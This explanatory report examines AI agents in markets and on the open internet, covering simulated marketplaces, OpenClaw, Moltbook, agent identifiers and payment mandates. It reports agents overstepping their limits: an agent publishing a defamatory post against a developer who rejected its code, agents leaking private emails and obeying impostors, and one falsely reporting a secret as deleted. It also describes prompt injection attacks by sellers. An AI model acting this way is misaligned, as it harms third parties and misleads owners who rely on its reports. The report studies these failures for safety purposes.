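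Nobody in Project Deal was trying to exploit the agents. Anthropic acknowledges that it didn't make the market especially competitive, and warns that real counterparties might use prompt injection or extract information that an agent should keep private. The MIT competition, where people had a reason to cheat, produced Inject+Voss within weeks. Researchers have tested in simulation whether sellers can use such tricks on buying agents across a whole market.

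## Magentic Marketplace: a simulated market with many agents

Magentic Marketplace is a simulated market in which AI agents shop for customers and sell for businesses. Microsoft Research released it as open-source software in October 2025. In the larger version, 100 customer agents choose among 300 businesses, whereas Project Deal had 69 participants, all of them colleagues. In some experiments, the businesses lie. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) used the market to measure how well agents buy and which sellers profit when agents buy badly.

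### One purchase from request to payment

The customers and businesses are fictional, and each business is either a Mexican restaurant or a contractor. One customer, Alice Babel, wants crispy flautas (rolled, fried tortillas) for about $10.99 from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music.

Alice's agent writes a search query and gets back a list of restaurants, ten to a page, with only a name and a short description of each. Casa Sabor Mexicano's description, for example, advertises cocktails and fresh salsas but doesn't mention that the restaurant has live music and no parking. To find out such details, the agent messages whichever restaurants it likes, and their agents answer from their own records. A restaurant that wants the order sends a proposal with dishes, quantities and prices, and her agent accepts by paying for it.

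The only actions in the market are searching, messaging, proposing, paying and checking for new messages. Only customer agents can search, so a cheap restaurant that nobody messages can't approach customers.

The researchers score each purchase with a simple formula:

utility = value × fit − price.

Fit is 1 if the order includes every dish and amenity the customer asked for, and 0 otherwise. Value is twice the average price of the dishes. If flautas cost $11 on average, Alice's dinner is worth $22 to her, and she gains $12 by paying $10 for it. If the restaurant turns out to have no live music, the dinner counts as worthless and she is $10 worse off. A real diner might still value the meal, so the formula probably exaggerates the loss when an order meets most but not all of a customer's requests. Consumer welfare, the main result of each experiment, is the total utility of all customers.

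### Agents compared with simple rules

Bansal and colleagues compared the agents with fixed rules that had perfect access to some of the information. One rule picked at random among restaurants that served the right dishes. Another picked the cheapest of those but ignored the amenities. A third picked at random among restaurants that met every requirement, regardless of price. The best possible result, about $2,200 for the restaurant market, came from always choosing the cheapest restaurant that met every requirement.

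With ordinary search, the leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, beat the random rule and the cheapest-price rule. This is the best evidence in the paper that such agents are useful. The cheapest-price rule had access to every price in the market, but the agents did better because they could ask about seating and music. When the researchers gave each agent the three best matches instead of having it search, GPT-4.1 came very close to the maximum. Some smaller models did much worse. Qwen3-14b often stopped before paying, or bought far too much.

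The researchers varied the number of search results from three to 100, and every model did worse with more, even though an agent can read a hundred descriptions in the time a person takes to read one. Microsoft's own summary of the research, *Magentic Marketplace*, gives these approximate totals for the restaurant market.

| Model | Welfare with 3 results | Welfare with 100 results |
|---|---|---|
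| GPT-4.1 | $1,850 | $1,700 |
| GPT-4o | $1,550 | $1,450 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $1,700 | $1,350 |
| GPT-5 | $2,000 | $1,400 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | $1,800 | $600 |

The paper reports a 44% fall for GPT-5, larger than the 30% in the table. It also notes that GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so this result may understate what the model could do.

Bansal and colleagues call the effect a paradox of choice, after the idea that people choose worse, or give up, when they have too many good options. The term is a little misleading here because most of the extra options were bad. The researchers built the market by creating a few candidate restaurants around each customer's order, or three per customer in a market of 300 restaurants and 100 customers. They also made sure that no customer's order was contained in another's. Most of the other 97 restaurants on Alice's list therefore had little chance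 of satisfying her, and the hard part was ruling them out.

Most models messaged only a handful of restaurants, however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash sent more than a hundred messages per customer, but its results still got worse. The researchers suspect that conversations with unsuitable restaurants clutter an agent's context window and bring in poor proposals early. Those early proposals would do little harm to an agent that waited for better ones.

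### Taking the first acceptable offer

The agents usually accepted the first proposal they received. When three restaurants sent proposals, Sonnet 4.5 accepted the earliest 93.3% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 86.7% and GPT-4o 100%. The lowest rate was 60%, for GPT-4.1 hiring contractors.

These percentages are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from about 15 purchases. With 14 out of 15, Sonnet 4.5's true rate could be as low as 68%, still far above the one in three expected from chance. GPT-4.1's nine out of 15 is compatible with almost no preference. Bansal and colleagues also describe a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the fastest business, but such a ratio can depend on a single purchase.

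Taking the earliest offer isn't always a mistake. A companion test of search rankings used three identical businesses, and if their proposals were also identical, a customer lost nothing by accepting the first. But an agent can't know whether the proposals match without waiting for the others, and habitually accepting the first hurts customers once sellers differ.

Suppose two restaurants serve the same flautas, which cost $8 to make. One charges $14 and replies in one second. The other charges $10 and replies in ten seconds. If 100 customer agents compare the offers, the cheaper restaurant makes every sale and earns a $200 profit. If 93 of them instead take the first acceptable offer and seven wait to compare, the faster restaurant earns a $558 profit and the cheaper one earns $14. Customers then pay $1,372 in total, $372 more than if they had all compared offers.

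The cheap restaurant gains nothing by cutting its price to $9, because the seven agents that wait would choose it anyway. If it instead bought faster software, replied first and raised its price to $14, its earnings per hundred customers would rise from $14 to $558, so the software would be worth up to $544 per hundred customers. The fast restaurant would have a similar reason to get even faster. Both would spend money on speed, but one would still reply second and the customers would get the same food.

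Prices could also rise above $14. The dinner is worth $22 to Alice, so an agent that accepts any offer below that figure gives sellers little reason to charge less. The economist Peter Diamond showed in 1971 that shops may all charge the monopoly price if checking a second shop takes each buyer even slight effort. Checking takes an AI agent almost no effort, but if the agent doesn't check, the effect on prices is the same.

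A marketplace could remove the reward for speed by holding all proposals for, say, 30 seconds and delivering them together. The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed something similar for stock exchanges in 2015, to stop traders from racing to beat each other by fractions of a millisecond.

### Where a seller appears on the list

When proposals arrive together, the order in which businesses are listed can still affect an agent's choice. In Microsoft's tests with identical businesses, GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose almost evenly among the three positions in the search results. The small model Qwen3-4B chose the last-listed restaurant 57.1% of the time and the last-listed contractor 66.7% of the time.

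Other experiments have also found that position affects what leading models choose. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) cites ACES, a test in which shopping agents using Claude, GPT-4.1 and Gemini chose products from the top half of the page 77% of the time. Microsoft's agents, unlike these, could question the businesses before paying, so the original order may affect their choices less.

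*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measured the effect in money. Across 14,976 choices, the agents picked the product they saw first 56.3% of the time, and about 65% of the time when the products were otherwise similar. For price-sensitive models, being listed first was worth a price difference of at most 3.2%, or $3.20 on a $100 pair of headphones. It was worth 14% for GPT-4o mini and more than 80% for two models that largely ignored price. But a cheaper rival could overcome these biases much more easily than a rule of buying from whoever answers first.

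### False claims and planted instructions

To test manipulation, Bansal and colleagues had businesses add false text to their descriptions. Some claimed fake honours, such as a mention in the Michelin guide, or invented 50,000 satisfied customers. Others warned of food poisoning at nearby restaurants. In the milder of two prompt injection attacks, a restaurant disguised its text as a system instruction to choose it every time. In the stronger one, it declared an emergency and claimed that a named competitor had closed after an *E. coli* outbreak and that the FBI was investigating the rest.

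Resistance to manipulation varied greatly by model. Sonnet 4.5 was almost completely unaffected. Gemini 2.5 Flash ignored the ordinary sales tricks but was sometimes swayed by the stronger injection. GPT-4o, Qwen3-4B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20b sent every payment to the dishonest business when it used prompt injection. Fake honours and invented customers also swayed Qwen3-4B and GPT-OSS-20b. The paper describes GPT-4.1 as resistant, although a caption in Microsoft's summary describes it as significantly more vulnerable than Gemini.

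An agent can resist fake honours by ignoring all honours, but then a restaurant that really is in the Michelin guide gets no credit for it. The simulation gave agents no way to check such claims. A real marketplace could verify certificates itself and display them separately from the seller's own text.

### Problems that need many agents

The failures described so far could occur even if each customer were shopping alone, but others arise only from how agents affect one another. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort these into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Agents miscoordinate when their goals are compatible but they fail to coordinate their actions. They conflict when their goals differ and they harm one another in pursuing them. They collude when they cooperate at someone else's expense, as in one of the report's case studies, on pricing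 algorithms at German petrol stations.

Congestion is a form of miscoordination. Suppose ten restaurants have ten tables each, and 100 customers want dinner. If every customer's agent runs on the same model and ranks the restaurants the same way, all 100 go to the same restaurant, where ten get a table and 90 have to start again. This can happen even if the ranking would be excellent advice for a single diner. If each agent had picked a restaurant at random, about 88 customers would have been seated on the first attempt.

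*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a simulation of this problem, in which shopping agents compete for ten pairs of headphones. When all the shoppers had mainstream tastes, the method for dividing up the headphones failed. When the researcher replaced four of them with shoppers who had contrarian tastes, the method worked and achieved 99.1% of the greatest possible total benefit. One example with hand-picked tastes can't show how common the problem would be. A mixture of models may help in real markets, since the ACES researchers found large differences in what models chose, as *AI-Mediation in Retail Markets* (2026) notes.

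Agents that run on the same model also share its errors. Suppose 100 customers are spread evenly over ten models and a planted instruction fools one of the models. Ten customers lose their money. If all 100 use a single model, the same instruction fools either everyone or no one. The average loss is the same if the attacker picks a target blindly, but an attacker can buy access to the popular model, test instructions in private and use only one that works. Errors can also spread through messages. *SocialReasoning-Bench*, a later Microsoft project, describes an earlier test on a social network of agents in which one malicious message led agents to disclose private data and then pass the message on.

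Magentic Marketplace is best at revealing conflict, since buyers and sellers want different prices and some sellers cheat. Sellers have a reason to compete on reply speed, but they can't invest in replying faster, so a race can't develop. Congestion can hardly appear, because the customers' orders are deliberately different and the scoring doesn't depend on whether a restaurant runs out of food or tables. The simulation is therefore close to 100 separate shopping trips, one for each customer. Business agents can't collude either, because they can only respond to customers and have no history with one another. The price pacts in the Vending-Bench Arena, by contrast, depended on emails between sellers and on repeated dealings.

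### Results from newer models

No one seems to have published a rerun of the whole market with 2026 models, and Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* project page still gives only the 2025 results. Newer experiments have tested parts of the market.

In *SocialReasoning-Bench*, buying agents each faced a single seller, who always opened above the most the buyer was willing to pay. Almost every negotiation ended in a deal, but GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash gave away nearly all of the bargaining surplus. These three models negotiated sensibly but still got a poor price in roughly 90% of cases, while the older GPT-4.1 made no real effort in 95%. Telling GPT-5.4 to push for the best deal raised its share of the surplus by only 12 percentage points. Because each buyer faced only one seller, the test can't show whether a newer agent would wait for an offer from a rival seller.

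*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) comes closer to addressing that question, from the seller's side. In one example, a selling agent received nearly identical opening bids, from $9.00 to $10.50. It immediately pursued the highest bidder, whose budget was about $25, and never approached another buyer who could have paid $40. It captured 1.5% of the available surplus. After training, the agent quoted its list price of $34.99 to every buyer before settling on one, and captured 84.7% of the surplus.

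Early offers can also influence agents that keep bargaining. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) studied markets in which buyers and sellers both post prices. The opening price varied widely from run to run, but once one side had posted a price, the other side's opening offers clustered around it.

Bansal and colleagues suspected that accepting the earliest proposal might reflect a deep limitation in how language models make decisions over time. Later results suggest that much of the problem comes from training. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) blame training models to please, which Anthropic and Andon Labs also suspected was behind Claudius's giveaways. Hua and Huang's team trained a small, four-billion-parameter model to bargain. Before training, it opened below its target price in 3% of negotiations as a buyer, and afterwards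 it did so in 78%. Across six tasks, it performed about as well as the far larger GPT-5.1. However, its training had covered those kinds of task, and waiting for a second offer is a different skill from making a low opening offer.

The 2026 evidence therefore suggests that newer agents still give in too easily, but it does not show how often they would accept the first of several offers.

### Customers who return and sellers who learn

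Magentic Marketplace is static, so Alice never eats at the same restaurant twice and no agent learns from past transactions. In a real town, a restaurant that lied about live music would lose her business. If it makes $6 by cheating on one dinner, it gives up $104 a year from a weekly customer who brings in $2 a visit. Repeat business would protect Alice only if her agent recorded the bad evening and used that record, and most models in *E-Commerce Bench* failed to get better prices from suppliers they already knew.

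Reviews could extend that protection to customers who have never been to the restaurant, but sellers can manipulate them. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) runs a market over many rounds and asks selling agents what they would do at the two moments when reputation is weakest: the start, when buyers have no history to check, and the final round. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) adds sellers who use several false identities, and compares markets where buyers can see reputations with markets where they can't. A dishonest seller with a bad reputation can open another account, so reviews are of limited use unless the marketplace knows who is behind each account.

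*BazaarBench* (2026) runs a market for longer. Its 100 agents buy and sell second-hand goods for 30 simulated days, with items and prices drawn from eBay, while the platform records who owns what and who has promised what to whom. The researchers then copy the day-30 market and run it for another week with different models or instructions. This lets them test how a new agent behaves in a market that already has a history, which Microsoft's version could not do.

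Manipulation could get much worse if sellers learn from their sales. Bansal and colleagues wrote their false descriptions in advance and never changed them, but a real business would notice which wording brought in orders. In *Toolflation* (2026), seller agents rewrite the descriptions of their software tools from round to round, and coding agents running on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol choose among the tools. The sellers spontaneously began to tailor the text to AI buyers, in ways that distorted the market. None of the five fixed texts manipulated Sonnet 4.5, but this is weak evidence of how an agent would fare against a seller who can revise its text every day and keep whatever sells.

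## OpenClaw and Moltbook: personal agents on the open internet

Everyone involved in the cases so far knew who owned the agents, and somebody at Anthropic, Andon Labs or Microsoft could switch them off. OpenClaw is free software that lets anyone run a persistent agent on their own computer. According to iAfrica, Austrian developer Peter Steinberger first released it as Clawdbot. It spread quickly in early 2026. Users sent their agents onto websites used by strangers, and in February one agent apparently attacked a man's reputation because he had rejected its work.

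### How OpenClaw differs from a hosted assistant

A hosted assistant such as ChatGPT runs on its developer's servers. The developer can monitor how people use it, change its rules overnight and close an account. OpenClaw's central program, the gateway, runs on the user's machine and connects a language model to chat apps, files, a web browser and other tools. The user chooses the model. With Claude or GPT, the company behind the model still receives each request and can refuse it, but anyone can download an open model and run it without involving a company.

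*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenClaw keeps an agent working between messages. By default, the gateway prompts the model every 30 minutes to work through a checklist in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. The agent might then answer an email or run a program, but if nothing needs attention, the user sees nothing. The user can also schedule jobs for particular times.

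The agent's memory is a set of text files, including a long-term memory, daily logs and SOUL.md, which describes its personality. The gateway sends the model its personality and instructions on every turn. The agent can edit all of these files, so a bad idea it picks up can become a standing instruction within a day.

The agent can by default use every file, password and service on the personal computer it runs on. *Agents Unleashed* notes that such agents can also spend their owners' money. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer* mentions an agent that wiped the inbox of an AI executive at Meta.

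Owners extend their agents with skills, which are add-on packages written by other people. The law firm Baker Botts warns that ClawHub, a repository of skills, does little vetting, and cites a Cisco finding that one skill in four contained a vulnerability. At that rate, an agent with five randomly chosen skills would have a 76% chance of carrying at least one vulnerable skill, although a vulnerability does not necessarily lead to an attack.

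### Moltbook

Moltbook is a forum, laid out like Reddit, where AI agents post, comment and vote, and humans are only supposed to watch. It opened on 28 January 2026. IBM credits the site to an OpenClaw agent named Clawd Clawderberg, owned by the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht.

The headline figures for Moltbook count registered agents. IBM reports more than 1.5 million, and Shapira and colleagues report 2.6 million within the first weeks. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) cites a study that counted more than 770,000 registered agents, of which about 90,704 (roughly 12%) were active over three weeks. These counts are second-hand, and Ruan's paper has not been peer-reviewed and promotes a blockchain token. But a large gap between registered and active agents is plausible because anyone could create accounts on the site without any checks.

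The number of people behind the agents was probably much smaller still. According to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, researchers at the security company Wiz found an exposed Moltbook database with 1.5 million login tokens and 35,000 email addresses. If each owner gave one address, there were about 43 agents per owner.

An active account may not be an autonomous agent. The agent may have posted on its own when the gateway woke it, its owner may have told it what to write, or a person may have posted directly under its name. A security researcher quoted by iAfrica said that nobody could verify which posts came from an AI. An early study from Tsinghua University attributed 54% of activity to humans, according to The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts by the software developer Scott Shambaugh. He says it is unclear whether this includes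 owners who only prompted their agents. 404 Media also described a huge amount of human activity presented as impressive AI behaviour.

Moltbook posts are therefore poor evidence of what agents do when left alone. The site's security risk is easier to establish. Fortune (2026) warns that millions of agents, many of them holding their owners' files and passwords, could read an instruction planted in a single post and act on it. That number is probably too high, since few accounts were active, but even tens of thousands of agents acting on it would be a serious problem.

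### The MJ Rathbun incident

Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. People download it about 130 million times a month. He explains in the first post in the series that AI tools had brought the project a surge of poor code, so the maintainers required every contribution to have a human behind it who understood the changes.

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to make the library faster. Willison (2026) notes that it was responding to a task labelled "Good first issue", which projects use to mark easy jobs for newcomers. Shambaugh rejected the contribution on 10 February under the human-involvement rule.

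The agent replied with a link to a 1,100-word post on its own website. The Register's *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026) quotes the reply: "Judge the code, not the coder." The post accused Shambaugh of prejudice and claimed that he felt threatened and was protecting his territory. According to Shambaugh, the agent had searched the internet for personal information about him and presented invented details as fact. The agent published an apology that Wednesday but kept submitting code to other projects. The news site Ars Technica had to retract its article about the incident because it included quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to Shambaugh.

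Six days after the attack, the agent's operator came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work, and supervised it with messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually told it to reply without asking first. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the hostile reaction, the operator's only correction was to tell the agent to "act more professional".

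The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md file, which described the agent as a god of scientific programming. Its instructions were to hold strong opinions, not to back down when right, and not to be unpleasant. It contained no instruction to attack anyone. The operator did not know when the lines about standing firm and championing free speech were added. The agent may have written them itself, perhaps after its time on Moltbook.

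Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted without direction at 75%, that the operator ordered or approved the attack at 20%, and that a human was pretending to be an agent at 5%. His best evidence is a record showing that the account was active day and night for 59 hours. The attack came eight hours in, and he thinks the research and writing happened too fast for a human working by hand. That makes a human pretending to be an agent unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the operator directed the attack, because an agent following an order would have worked just as fast. The operator had an obvious reason to play down any involvement.

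Nobody can now check this, because the operator deleted the machines the agent ran on, along with its internal files, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) treats the incident as a real-world case of an agent trying to coerce a maintainer, with more certainty than the evidence allows.

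### Who could have stopped it

The operator could have stopped the agent at any time but let it run for six more days. The operator later deleted the agent, contradicting its claim in an online comment that an operator can do little to correct an autonomous agent beyond adding a note to its instructions. The operator had also run the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, a precaution that security experts often recommend. This protected the operator's personal data but not Shambaugh.

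No one else had as much control over the agent as its operator. The operator rotated between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did, and if one had cut it off, the others would still have been available. OpenClaw's developers cannot shut down copies that run on other people's machines. GitHub, the site where the dispute took place, told The Register that it allows automated accounts if the account holder gives a valid email address and takes responsibility for what the account does. The Register wrote to the address linked to the agent and had received no reply when it published. GitHub could have closed the account, but the agent could have carried on elsewhere.

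Shambaugh could only reject the code, defend himself in public and ask the unknown operator to turn the agent off. He was unusually well prepared because he already knew how such agents worked and had time to write a rebuttal the same day. In a later post, he called for rules to identify AI agents, trace their owners and make operators liable, with platforms required to enforce them. Even if a court would hold the operator responsible, someone in Shambaugh's position would first have to identify the operator.

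### The Agents of Chaos study

Shapira and colleagues had much better records than Shambaugh, because they owned the agents they studied and kept the conversations. They set up six OpenClaw agents and invited 20 AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break them. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an email account, access to the chat service Discord, and its own virtual machine, which ran around the clock. The agents could run any command on their machines and rewrite their own instructions. The description of the set-up mentions no bank account or payment card.

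The agents did most of what strangers asked, as long as the request did not look harmful. One gave a researcher a list of 124 emails and then the full text of nine, though the researcher had no right to see them. Another refused to reveal a Social Security number but handed over the whole email that contained it, along with bank details. An agent named Ash accepted an impostor as its owner, deleted its own memory files and gave the impostor administrative access.

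Shortly after the two weeks ended, an impostor also persuaded Ash to email all its contacts a fabricated accusation against a named person. To the recipients, this would have looked much like the MJ Rathbun attack, although here a human had ordered it.

Shapira and colleagues trace these failures to the agents having no reliable representation of whom they serve. Only a line of text in an agent's instructions identifies its owner, and a language model receives instructions and ordinary data in the same stream. The agents tended to satisfy whoever made the most urgent, recent or forceful request. Claudius had the same problem with its staff election, but these agents could also run commands on a computer.

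**Reporting work as done when it was not.** A researcher asked an agent named Ash to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it wiped its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone. The email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website, and Ash's owner had to reinstall the software. In another case, Ash announced more than a dozen times that it would stop responding, then answered the next person who wrote to it.

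Such reports undermine the supervision a busy owner is likely to rely on. If the workshop's agent reports that it has cancelled a duplicate order for oak, the owner will not cancel it herself. She needs confirmation from the sawmill, because the agent's report may be false.

A stranger told two agents to answer each other, and they kept talking for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens. At an illustrative $3 per million tokens, that costs only 18 cents. The bigger problem is that the conversation had no end point. Agents also responded to small requests by starting background programs that would run forever, and then reported success.

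The agents resisted some attacks. One rejected more than 14 attempts to claim false authority, and another refused to tamper with stored emails. An agent named Doug warned a second agent, Mira, that the same researcher was probing them both, and Mira became more cautious. But an agent named Ash, without being asked, sent another agent a document that an outsider was using to control Ash's behaviour.

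The study was designed to show that these failures can happen and does not estimate how often they do. Its testers were experts trying to cause trouble. It is also weaker evidence about long unattended runs than its two-week length might suggest, because humans started most of the agents' actions and the scheduled wake-ups often failed. Even after a software update fixed some of the faults, the agents rarely pursued a goal without detailed instructions. Axios (2026) reports a separate security test of OpenClaw in which 70% of prompt injection attacks succeeded, which suggests that the refusals depended heavily on the model and the attack.

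Better engineering could fix some of these problems, for example by giving Ash a tool that deletes emails or a reliable way to recognise its owner. Shapira and colleagues doubt that it can fix the confusion between instructions and data.

### Identifiers and incident records

Even if OpenClaw had been better built, Shambaugh would still not have learned from it whom to contact. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving an identifier to each running instance of an AI system, rather than only to the underlying model. Anyone dealing with an instance could use its identifier to look up information such as its safety certifications or whom to contact if it malfunctions. They considered identifiers most useful for systems that make payments or contact real people.

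Their later paper, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), adds shared systems outside the agent. Shapira and colleagues summarise the systems' three functions as linking actions to an agent or person, shaping how agents interact, and responding to problems through incident reports and ways to reverse harmful actions.

An identifier could work like a car's number plate, which lets a witness report a driver without learning the driver's name. Shambaugh could have complained to the registrar, who could have forwarded the complaint to the operator with a deadline. However, the operator already knew about the attack and did nothing, so contact alone might have achieved little. The registrar would also need some power over operators who ignore complaints, such as suspending the identifier on every site that requires one.

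Agent identifiers would also improve incident records. *Incident 1373*, the AI Incident Database's entry on the agent MJ Rathbun, gathers six reports but lists the deployer as unknown. Without an identifier, nobody could link it to a later entry about the same agent under a new name. The operator was able to destroy the agent's files, so a useful record would also need logs that somebody else keeps.

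The privacy objection is serious. A personal agent might book its owner's medical appointments, apply for jobs and argue with the landlord. If it shows the same identifier everywhere, the sites it visits can combine their records and reconstruct much of the owner's life. Using a different identifier on each site would prevent this, but the registrar would still be able to link them. Schlicht has said he wants Moltbook to provide a "central AI identity", according to Axios. The database that Wiz found, which also held private messages between agents, shows what a leak from such a registry could expose.

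Dishonest operators can also evade the system by registering under a false name, stealing an identifier or omitting their own. iAfrica reported that, for a period, anyone could take login tokens from Moltbook and post as somebody else's agent. Cryptographic signatures make an identifier harder to forge, but they don't help if the signing key is on the same computer as an agent that gives files to strangers. A valid signature shows which account sent a message, but not whether the agent or its owner wrote it, which was the main uncertainty about MJ Rathbun.

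Agents are hardest to identify when they run on local models. A company that hosts a model could attach an identifier to everything its agents send, but nobody can do this for an open model on a home computer. Shambaugh makes the same point about safety filters, which the large AI companies can apply only to their own services.

A receiving site such as GitHub could enforce the rule by refusing any agent without an identifier, but it could stop unlabelled agents from posing as people only by asking its human users to prove who they are. That seems excessive for keeping bad code out of a charting library. Identity checks are easier to justify for payments, since banks already identify their customers and can require signed authority before an agent spends anything. Identifiers will therefore probably spread first in payments, which would not have helped Shambaugh.

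### What has been adopted

So far, adoption is partial and mostly voluntary. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative that prioritises identity, authorisation and security. Shapira and colleagues welcome it but question whether current agents can support such standards. The Register points out that GitHub's rule for automated accounts does not specify whether the account holder must answer complaints.

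Companies have more control over the agents they run themselves. OpenAI gives its own persistent agents identities and isolated environments, and uses automatic review and monitoring. The documentation for OpenClaw's October release, *v2026.10.1* (2026), has sections on identity, roles and provenance. These features may help a careful owner keep track of an agent, but an operator who wants to stay anonymous can still run an older version or change the code.

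## Payment mandates: how a user's authority reaches an agent

When someone pays online by card, the shop and the bank assume the cardholder has looked at the basket and pressed the button. Passwords and fingerprint checks are meant to confirm that the right person is there. An AI agent can send an order with a valid card number when nobody is there. The shop can't tell whether the cardholder sent the agent, whether a thief is running it, or whether a genuine agent has misunderstood its instructions.

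Merchants have good reason to want proof that a user authorised an agent's payment. *The Next AI Frontier*, an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that a US bank generally refunds a cardholder for an unauthorised payment and may then recover the money from the merchant, unless the merchant can prove authorisation. Without an accepted form of proof for agents, merchants will probably rely on their existing fraud filters, which block legitimate agents as well as fraudulent ones.

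A mandate, which records in advance what an agent may do, could supply that proof. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a public specification for mandates that the user signs cryptographically. It launched in September 2025 with more than 60 supporting firms, including Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Google has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for passkeys. The AP2 roadmap focused the first version on purchases made with the user present. The current version, 0.2, also specifies how purchases work when the user is away.

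### A purchase with the user present

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every language model, including the user's own agent, as a potential attacker. The agent may shop and draft documents, but conventional software has to do the checking.

That software relies on two standard tools, digital signatures and hashes. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A hash is a short fingerprint of a document, and it changes if anyone alters the document.

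1. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs a description of the goods and the price.
2. The agent drafts two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the user is buying, and the payment mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card.
3. A "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls, shows both mandates to the user. She approves them, for example with her fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs them.
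4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, such as a digital wallet, which holds the card details. The provider checks the mandate, sometimes together with the card network, and issues a token that stands in for the card number.
5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the merchant, which compares the mandate with the basket it signed.
6. The merchant's payment processor checks that the token belongs to that basket and takes the payment. The merchant and the processor each issue a signed receipt.

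Both mandates contain the hash of the merchant's signed basket, so a thief who steals the payment mandate can't use it to pay for a different basket. The documentation for Google's wider shopping standard, the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business and the payment mandate as protecting the funds. The merchant doesn't need the card details and the bank doesn't need the basket's contents, but in a dispute an investigator can use the shared hash to match the two mandates.

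According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, an ordinary checkout page could often replace this procedure, because the user sees the finished basket anyway. Mandates matter more when the user doesn't see the basket.

### Two tickets under $200

Suppose a user tells her agent on Monday to buy two concert tickets when they go on sale on Friday, for less than $200 in total. There is no basket to approve yet, so she signs two "open" mandates that contain conditions. The open checkout mandate lists the acceptable tickets, the quantity and the permitted sellers. The open payment mandate sets the maximum amount and the permitted payees. Both include the agent's public key, so only that agent can use them.

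On Friday the agent finds two tickets for $190, including fees. The seller signs the basket, and the agent completes a "closed" version of each mandate and signs it with its own key. It then presents the open and closed versions together. The credential provider checks that $190 is within the limit and that the seller is a permitted payee. The seller checks that the basket contains exactly two acceptable tickets. Either can refuse, or ask that the user approve the purchase herself.

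Some instructions are hard to express this way. AP2 identifies goods by product number, and a ticket seller may not have published any numbers on Monday. AP2 also has no built-in condition for being near the stage. Developers can create new conditions, but a merchant must refuse any mandate with a condition it doesn't recognise, so fewer merchants may accept a more exact instruction.

The timing is also awkward because this mandate has to last until Friday. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish, and its sample mandate lasts one hour. However, the user can add an earliest payment date so that the agent can't spend the money on Tuesday.

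The checks stop some errors and miss others.

| What goes wrong | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent tries to pay $240 | The credential provider refuses |
| The agent orders three tickets or adds a T-shirt | The seller refuses |
| A thief copies the open mandates | The thief can't use them without the agent's secret key |
| Someone swaps the basket after the mandate is complete | The hashes no longer match, so the purchase fails |
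| The agent picks the worst seats that meet the conditions | The purchase goes through |
| The agent drafts a mandate for the wrong night and the user approves it | The purchase goes through |
| The agent buys from two permitted sellers at once | Both purchases may go through |

The wrong night is the most troublesome case, because every signature is valid and every company has done its job. The agent wrote the conditions and the user missed the error, so the signed mandate proves that she approved Saturday, even though she meant a different night. AP2 requires the agent to repeat back what it thinks she wants, which gives her a chance to notice the mistake.

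The double purchase exploits a gap in the rules. AP2 forbids an agent to sign a second purchase under the same mandate unless it has a receipt showing that the first one failed, but an agent that an attacker has taken over can ignore this rule. The specification allows the credential provider to reject overlapping purchases but doesn't require it to. In the worst case, the user gets four tickets and pays nearly $400, although each payment is within the $200 limit. AP2 suggests protecting the agent's signing key with ordinary code that the language model can't overrule, which would help if developers do it properly.

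Developers could get the units of a payment limit wrong. AP2 defines the limit on a single payment as a whole number of cents, but one example in its documentation sets the maximum at 100.50. A developer who followed that example and read 20000 as dollars would turn a $200 limit into $20,000.

In one of the two arrangements that AP2 describes, the company that provides the agent runs the trusted surface and signs the mandate on the user's behalf. The merchant relies on the company's assurance that she consented. This is simpler to set up, but if she later claims that the company's app never showed her the mandate, the main evidence against her comes from the company she is accusing.

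### Other payment schemes

OpenAI and the payments company Stripe released the Agentic Commerce Protocol two weeks after AP2. It connects a chatbot to a shop's checkout. Fortune (2025) reported that the protocol uses an encrypted payment token and that the user agrees to each step. Stripe presents it as an open standard that lets merchants keep their payment provider.

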